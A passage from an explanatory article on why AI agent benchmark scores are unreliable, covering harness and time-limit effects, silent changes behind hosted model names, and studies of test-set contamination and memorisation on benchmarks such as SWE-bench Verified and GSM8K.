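The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic tested 227 problems with ten attempts each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect had the same direction for several Anthropic models, but the company has not tested other developers' models rigorously. It advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

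Details that seem irrelevant can also matter. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether agents choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt names no provider. The agent chose Azure, but the evaluators then noticed that its username, "azureuser", appeared in every file path, so they couldn't tell whether the choice reflected the model's own preference. In another of Microsoft's tests, several models wrote the same application in .NET on Windows and in Python or Node.js on Linux. Microsoft gives no effect sizes for these cases, but using a neutral username and recording the operating system take almost no effort.

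### Time limits

On Terminal-Bench, time limits can matter much more than memory limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. Over half of the failed trials had run out of time. The share was 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness and 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code, though each harness ran a different set of models.

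They also ran OpenAI's models in two harnesses, OpenAI's own Codex and the benchmark's simple baseline, Terminus-2. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower. An earlier abstract by Buchanan, Linderman and Re gives the largest drop as 29.9 points.

Buchanan and colleagues then raised the limits to 32 times the original. The gap for GPT-5.4 closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. With the standard limits, a reader would conclude that these models are much less capable in Terminus-2, when they are mostly just slower.

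Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, solved more tasks as its time limit grew, but then leveled off below the strongest models. Running a benchmark with a very long time limit can therefore help separate slow agents from agents that can't do the task.

A limit in minutes also makes the score depend on how fast the model's servers respond. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but it hasn't measured the effect. A token limit would avoid this problem, but Buchanan and colleagues found that the size of the limit can also change how well an agent appears to perform.

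### How much the harness matters

Large harness effects also occur on SWE-bench Verified. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in their own minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so noise can't explain the difference. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved about 35% of tasks with one attempt and about 60% with five. R2E-Gym seems to have mostly made the model less reliable, and the model could apparently still solve many of the tasks.

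*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 64.7% and 78.4% on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, depending on the harness. Changing the model had a larger effect. With the Terminus-2 harness, scores rose from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven agent benchmarks into one shared harness and ran 15 models on them, more than 400,000 runs in all. They kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria, and compared their scores with those that the benchmarks' creators had reported. Some scores rose and others fell:

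| Benchmark | Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database tasks | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

The original AgentBench harness required models to write their actions in a particular text format. GPT-3.5-Turbo often got the format wrong, and structured tool calls removed many of those errors. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the ranking of the two models reversed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or caused formatting errors in the shared harness.

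These comparisons changed the prompts, tool formats and control loops together, and they used published scores instead of new runs in the original harnesses. They show that the combination matters, but they can't separate the effect of each part or rule out changes in the hosted models.

The harness can also affect the apparent gain from a new model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSPEX*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses:

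| Model | AgentSPEX | Live-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 77.2% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| Change in points | −0.2 | −6.8 | −1.2 |

The results have no error bars. If each score comes from one run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a change is about 2.1 points. The changes in AgentSPEX and mini-SWE-agent would then be indistinguishable from zero, while the 6.8-point drop in Live-SWE-agent would be too large to be due to chance alone. AgentSPEX, which has the smallest change, is the developers' own harness. The Opus 4.5 score for Live-SWE-agent combines a published result with a local run, which makes the drop harder to interpret. Still, someone who used only Live-SWE-agent would probably have concluded that the upgrade made the model worse at programming.

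### Harness effects with reruns as a control

Most harness comparisons don't include a second run of the same model in the same harness as a control. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to provide this control. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with many tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

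On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. No harness did best with every model. On 445 easier tasks, tested with four of the models, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within five points at 90% confidence.

One result shows how easily a false harness effect can arise. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. An evaluator who had done only the second run would have reported a difference between the harnesses.

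But some harness effects in the study were real. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. A likely cause is the limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached that limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit helped, though not by a statistically significant amount. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the easier tasks.

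GLM-5.3-Flash also cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. According to Liu and Han's summary, its results were similar. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, mostly within noise, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

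These findings are compatible with the gaps of 20 and 30 points on Terminal-Bench. Liu and Han compared three mature harnesses and gave most runs of their two self-hosted models six to twelve times the usual time. Harnesses probably matter most when time is short or when the model and harness are poorly matched. The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can matter too. In a study Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

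### One harness for every model, or the best for each

If harness effects depend on the model, evaluators have to decide whether to run every model in the same harness or each model in the one that suits it best.

When evaluators run models in a shared harness, they can attribute a difference in scores to the models, at least under that one condition. Zhu and colleagues defend their shared harness on these grounds and do not claim that it removes harness effects. But a shared harness may suit some models better than others. A harness in which GPT-3.5-Turbo beats GPT-4o by 27 points is probably a poor fit for GPT-4o. Training can produce the same kind of bias. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when run in another.

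Each model's best harness is closer to what a customer will use, because developers often adapt their products to a particular model. For example, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) mentions that the company optimizes its harness before each model release.

However, choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. If three harnesses are equally good and each has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the three scores is on average about 1.3 points too high. The inflation grows with the number of harnesses tried. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the harness on other tasks, or by running the chosen harness again and reporting only the new score.

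A fixed harness seems the better default for comparing successive versions of a model, because a new harness could account for the whole gain. But if its developers tuned the fixed harness to the old model, it may understate what the new one can do, which is one possible explanation for the drop in Live-SWE-agent. The evaluator can check by running both models in both the old and the new harness. If the new model does better in each, the conclusion that it improved doesn't depend on the choice of harness.

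### Changes behind an unchanged model name

All of these comparisons assume that the model stays the same between runs. An evaluator who stores the model's weights can ensure this, but one who uses a hosted model through a company's API has to trust that the same name still refers to the same model.

Many companies offer model names with a fixed version or date, which suggest that the model won't change. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may still replace their software or hardware, or modify the model to block new jailbreaks. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that the configuration now offered as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` may differ from the one an evaluator tested earlier, even if the provider considers it the same model.

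Errors in hosting can also change a model's behavior. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such bugs. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes made the servers choose the wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations.

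Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect the decline that users were reporting, and the company blames this partly on noise. If misrouted requests had a success rate ten points lower than normal, for example, the average score on a set of questions would fall by only 1.6 points even in the worst hour, about as much as it might move between two ordinary runs. The effect was much larger for some users, because once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too. An agent makes many requests in a row, so the bug could have spoiled entire runs.

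The harness can change while the model and its API stay the same. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to three changes:

- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. It fixed this on April 10.
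- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep messages between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words. It removed this on April 20.

The new instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings in February and again in late March was testing two different systems under the same model name.

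Frequent updates make this kind of change hard to avoid. According to research that Liu and Han cite, popular coding harnesses release more than two versions a day, and 35 consecutive releases of one harness nearly doubled its token use without significantly raising a fixed model's score. Microsoft warns that self-updating tools can alter results within days, and recommends recording the versions of the harness, the model and the other tools with every score.

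A safety filter in front of the model can have an even larger effect. When Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, its score on one set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026), a commentary on the episode, reports that only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable 5. A new safety classifier sent the others to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero. If Fable 5 had solved all three, it would have scored 25%, close to the reported figure. The low score may therefore describe the service fairly for those tasks, but it gives almost no information about whether the model got worse.

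Outsiders can detect some changes without running a full benchmark. Some services return log probabilities, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each possible token. An evaluator can collect them for the same prompt at different times and test whether they have shifted by more than their usual variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that this can reveal even a single step of additional training. However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

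*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters have changed, and tries to keep the cost of monitoring low. Such a test can warn an evaluator that old and new scores may not be comparable, but it doesn't measure how much the scores have changed. A tiny change in the weights might trigger it without affecting any task. Monitoring the API would also have missed the 2026 problems in Claude Code, because the API had not changed.

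## Experiments that test whether models have memorised the samples

An old sample can stop measuring what it used to, even when the evaluator controls the model, the harness and the machine. Suppose two models attempt the `kernS` bug in SymPy. If the first finished training before SymPy's developers published their fix, it has to find the mistake itself. If the second trained on the corrected code, it may reproduce the fix from memorised code. The dataset's content hash is the same in both cases, so pinning can't reveal the difference.

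### How test samples get into training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways benchmark questions get into training data. Crawlers collect the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups repeat its questions. Datasets for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) contain similar questions and answers. Some developers add test items on purpose to raise their models' scores. Filtering out the original file isn't enough, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026).

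Filtering can also fail on exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found that one of the published training datasets for the model Olmo 3 contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected the error.

When a task comes from public software, its fix is usually online before the benchmark exists. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) therefore separates leaks of a test item from leaks of the material it was built from. Its other three types of contamination are later events that reveal an answer, question templates familiar from training, and answers the model finds during the run. Keeping the test items private prevents only the first type, leaks of the items themselves.

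### How much exposure can raise a score

The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to contaminate a model on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect.

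Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for the others. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to reduce noise may therefore also maximize the effect of memorization. But these models had at most 344 million parameters, so the number of copies needed is probably different for commercial models, which are far larger.

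In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) isolated the effect of exposure to the answers with 2,048 new tasks that reasoning alone can't solve. Each task offers four values to insert into a database query or a short program, and only a private table records which one is right. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task only one copy had seen the answer. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%, even though the training data repeated each record 32 times. The gain could be quite different on an ordinary benchmark, because a model can often solve a task without having seen the answer.

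Gains from contamination can also be smaller than gains from training on more clean data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, 53.3% when fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks, and 61.2% when fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

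### Collecting the test set a second time

Outside researchers usually can't control a model's training or inspect its data, but they can build a new test set by the same procedure as the old one and compare the scores. A model that has memorized the old samples should do worse on the new ones.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. They took photographs from the same website as the original images and from a similar period, and gave human annotators the same instructions. All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points.

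Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old ones. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. But the models' ranking barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained how this could happen despite careful matching. The original replication matched images by the share of annotators who agreed with the label, using only about ten annotators per image. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one that always lands heads and one that is fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles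 have identical records, but about half of the remaining fair coins will land tails on the next flip.

Some of the new images had high agreement only by luck. In the original measurement, average agreement was 71% for the old images and 73% for the new. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image, the figures were 85.2% and 80.7%. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

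Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the design to language models. Human writers produced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates the popular GSM8K benchmark in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Zhang and colleagues then checked the match in several ways:

- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.
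- When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.
- Two models older than GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which is evidence that memorization partly explains them.

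A model may have seen the test even if it shows no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had seen GSM8K but could solve new problems of that difficulty anyway. Mistral Large, for example, was the only model in its family without a gap, and its developers probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. A model that does show a gap may still be able to reason. Phi-2's score fell by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved over half of them.

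### A twin for SWE-bench Verified

Twins are harder to build for software tasks because repositories differ so much. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues found that models could name the file a fix had changed in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but at most 53% of tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench. Some of that gap could come from clearer bug reports or more predictable code in SWE-bench.

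Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, reduced these differences by pairing SWE-bench Verified tasks with other bug fixes from the same repositories. The two fixes in a pair had merge dates within a year of each other, similar amounts of issue text, and nearly the same number of changed files. Yang and colleagues dropped a pair if either issue named the file, which left 100 pairs. The model saw only the repository's name and the issue text, and had three guesses at the file:

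| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Matched fixes | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 (−3 to 23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 (−7 to 21) |

Both gaps point toward memorization, but the intervals include zero. At this level of noise, an evaluator would need about 340 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. The matched fixes were also public, so GPT-4.1 could have trained on both sides of every pair. The comparison can therefore detect memorization only if it helps more on the benchmark tasks than on the matched fixes. It also measures how well a model finds the right file, which is only one step in repairing a bug.

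### Changing the numbers, the wording and the options

A second approach alters the original samples so that a memorized answer no longer helps but the ability to solve the problem still does. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their contaminated models on two altered versions of MATH, one with reworded problems and one with changed numbers. The gain from contamination disappeared on both, so these models had memorized the exact text.

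With other models, rewording can miss most of a leak. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on 100 GSM8K problems and compared their scores on those problems with their scores on 100 held-out ones. The leak raised scores by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. Comparing only the originals with the paraphrases would show the difference of about 6 points and miss roughly three quarters of the gain, although the 95% interval for that share is 50% to 113%. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the leak added 18 points, but the model scored 3 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, so the comparison would not have detected the leak.

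The two experiments probably gave different results because Opoku and Banahene started with models that could already do some arithmetic. Such a model may learn how to solve the leaked problem, which still helps after rewording. The tiny models in the MATH experiment could solve almost no problems on their own and had only the text to rely on.

Paraphrasing can also produce false alarms, because a rewritten question may be harder or less natural. Opoku and Banahene mention a study in which uncontaminated models lost about 21 points on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. As a control, they wrote new problems, kept them private, and measured how much rewriting alone changed the scores. The control made the test very cautious. Their full rule for claiming contamination detected a simulated ten-point advantage on the public wording in only 5 to 11% of audits.

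Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that training on the correct answers can raise a model's score even when the questions are reworded. Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM on 100 science questions, each followed by the text of the correct option. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions, by 51 points when they reworded the questions but kept the options, and by 24 points when they reworded both.

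Reordering the options counters memorisation of the correct letter, but not of the answer's text. Singh rotated the options through all four positions in every condition, and the effect of exposure remained. Shuffling the questions in a benchmark can be more informative. A model trained on the whole file may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, and shuffling doesn't make any question harder. Opoku and Banahene recommend this test, developed by Oren and colleagues, for obtaining positive evidence of contamination, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

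### Disguising a whole repository

In a task-driven run, the evaluator can alter the environment as well as the question. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the repositories of SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. They reworded the issue, reordered definitions within files, rewrote the code near the bug, and renamed files and functions. In Django, for instance, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names, so the same tests could grade the result. Before using the reordered and rewritten code, they checked that the bug was still present and that everything else still worked.

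| Model | Original | All disguises | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may explain its larger drop. For the other three, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. The agents also had to search more. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 before it submitted the same patch.

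To check whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding newer ones. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. This evidence is useful but not very strong, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, which noise could plausibly hide.

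The drop on the older tasks also has two possible causes, because renaming everything removes two advantages at once. A model may have memorised the fix for a particular bug, or it may have learned how Django works from the many examples of Django code in its training data. General knowledge of Django is useful to any programmer who works with the library, and most people wouldn't call using it cheating.

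### Asking models to complete the test

The third approach tests recall directly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both models scored 0% on a newer set of problems. Some endings are easy to guess, so Llama3.1-8B and the newer set serve as controls.

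This memorisation had misled researchers studying training methods. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's math scores even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. Contamination can therefore inflate a model's score and also make a useless training method look effective.

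Other tests hide one of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to restore it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. They still restored some of the wrong answers in the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a recall rate on an established benchmark means little unless it is compared with the rate on new questions.

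### OpenAI's test of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an automated recall test of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI chose models that answer without a long reasoning phase and acknowledged that they probably differ considerably in ability.

GPT-5 questioned the model under test about every task in the benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 had the identifier, description, reference fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to elicit any details of the task that the model had memorised, and adapted its approach to earlier replies. It could change the system prompt and the question, and write the opening words of the model's answer.

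After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then manually reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced parts of a fix or of the task text for at least some tasks:

- **GPT-5.2** received a Django task's identifier and a phrase from its description, which said that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and produced the exact new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint had not mentioned passwords.
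- **Claude Opus 4.5** received the identifier and a short description of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. It gave the file and function, quoted a comment word for word, and reproduced the four lines of code that the fix had changed.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only an identifier, according to OpenAI. It gave details of the task text and the fix verbatim, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.

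The Gemini example is the most convincing, because the prompt contained so little. The Astropy lines are weaker evidence of a leaked solution. The fix deleted them from the library's public code, so the model could have learned them without seeing the benchmark or the fix. GPT-5.2 reproduced the right condition but put it a few lines too early, so its patch would reject users who log in with another field, such as an email address.

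OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks fell into each category, so the test shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much they had seen. Chen and colleagues give percentages from a similar experiment in which people revealed each issue to a model piece by piece. They found clear signs of leakage for more than 65% of the tasks with every model they tested, and recall of the patch or the tests for more than 18%. The larger figure includes recall of affected files and function names, which a model that knows the library well might sometimes guess.

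### What recall proves about a score

Recall shows that a model has probably seen the material, but not that this changed its score. If a model could have fixed a bug anyway, remembering the fix does not raise its score. Singh also distinguishes exposure from its effect.

The effect is clearest when the tests require something that the task doesn't mention. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A skilled programmer without this knowledge could write a good solution and still fail the tests.

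This supports OpenAI's view that scores on the benchmark increasingly depend on exposure. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score, but OpenAI shows the model's reasoning for only one of them. That one involved Django's release notes, not a copy of the benchmark, so keeping SWE-bench secret would not have prevented it.

Another way to estimate the effect is to remove the suspicious tasks and recalculate the score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench datasets for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged problems from its headline results for Claude Opus 4.7. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed flagged tasks from the scores of the ten leading submissions on two leaderboards. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by more than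 20% on tasks that take a developer one to four hours, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks.

These drops may overstate the effect of contamination. A model could have solved some of the removed tasks without having memorised them, and a correct solution may look like a memorised one, especially when the fix is short. If the screen therefore flags solved tasks more often than unsolved ones, removing the flagged tasks lowers the score even of a model that has memorised none of them.

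*SWE Atlas* compared its agents' successful patches with the reference fixes and found little similarity, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely. But a model can memorise which file to change, or what a parameter is called, and write the rest of the patch differently.

### Private tests, marker strings and encryption

Benchmark creators can try to keep their samples out of training data by putting a unique string of characters, often called a canary, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then remove any document that contains the string, and an evaluator can later check whether a model has learned it. This filtering works only if developers apply it, and it misses copies without the string, such as a blog post that discusses one question. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, introduced such a string, but *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used benchmarks,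 ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have none.

OpenAI recommends using marker strings strictly and releasing datasets with password protection. Even if the password is public, a crawler that collects the file can't read the questions, while a researcher can easily open it. The protection lasts until someone posts the decrypted text.

A private test set offers stronger protection, though testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its provider. Zhang and colleagues accepted this risk for GSM1k but held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. They also promised to publish everything once three open-source models from different families reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. Outsiders could then check the problems.

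Secrecy without such a promise makes the scores hard to trust. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it chose or checked the tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests are fair, whether the tasks suit OpenAI's models, or how other companies' models would perform.

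*Excess Separability* proposes that creators build a second, matched set of samples when they release a benchmark. The simplest way would be to split one pool of samples at random and keep half private. This avoids most of the trouble with ImageNet, where the second set came from a different pool years later. Recht and colleagues would have preferred such a hidden half but knew of none. Splitting the pool takes little effort at the start, and it seems the best compromise because outsiders can still inspect the public half. It can't help with tasks whose solutions were already online, since both halves would then have leaked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own public repositories. Its locked environment stops agents from looking up the fixes during a run, but models may have memorized them in training.

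### Training on tasks that resemble the test

A developer can also raise a score without training on any test sample, by training on tasks of the same kind. GSM8K, for example, includes a training set for this purpose. The developers of Qwen 2.5 used it and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test. A detection method in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) gave Qwen 2.5 a contamination score of 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions. Training on similar tasks is legitimate, but the model's score then reflects performance after specific preparation.

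Spiesberger and colleagues studied a less deliberate version of this by searching Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, examples that use different words but teach the solution to a test item. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does the same. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters combined removed only 0.6% of the MBPP pairs and 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs. The MBPP duplicates may exist more because the exercises are common than because the test leaked.

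The effect on scores can still be large. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate they estimated for real data, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on the half that had not been duplicated. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was already scoring close to chance there, so its score had little room to fall.

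The gain spreads to unseen items of the same type, so the model would score higher on both the original benchmark and a new set written to match it, such as GSM1k, and comparing the two would not reveal the gain. To detect the gain, an evaluator needs a different benchmark of the same ability, preferably one on which the model scores well above chance.

The same problem affects agents, which developers increasingly train in simulated environments. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents. Its developers checked them for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning against 3,251 test items, including items from three versions of Terminal-Bench. This is a sensible check for copied tasks, but it covers only the instructions. A training task could have different instructions and still share the benchmark's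 tools, file layout and style of tests.

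## Benchmarks that refresh or generate their samples

Developers can't train on samples that don't exist yet, so some benchmarks regularly add new samples and label each with its date, while others use a program to generate new samples on demand. Both approaches limit memorization, but they can also mean that this year's model and last year's answered different questions.

### How date windows work

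*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collects programming problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date of each contest. An evaluator can then test a model only on problems from after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date instead, a cautious choice because it comes after the cutoff. By May 2024, the benchmark had 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023.

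Contest problems need little extra checking, because thousands of participants have already tried to solve them. Jain and colleagues left out problems that have several correct answers or are likely to be too hard for even the best models. They had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs for problems from websites that keep their tests secret.

Repository tasks take much more work. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated most of what the SWE-bench team had done by hand:

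1. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories. They kept the 153,400 or so that resolved an issue, changed the tests and met a few other conditions.
2. A language model read each project's installation files and wrote a recipe for building the environment. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.
3. They ran the tests before and after the fix, and filtered the tasks by much the same rule as SWE-bench.
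4. Another model, fine-tuned on the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified, labeled each task for clarity, difficulty and the fairness of its tests.

This produced 21,336 tasks, of which 294 went into the benchmark. The automatic labels are a weak substitute for human review. On held-out examples, the model's labels matched the human ratings of the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common rating. According to the SWE-rebench website, some tasks may be unsolvable, which would lower every model's score.

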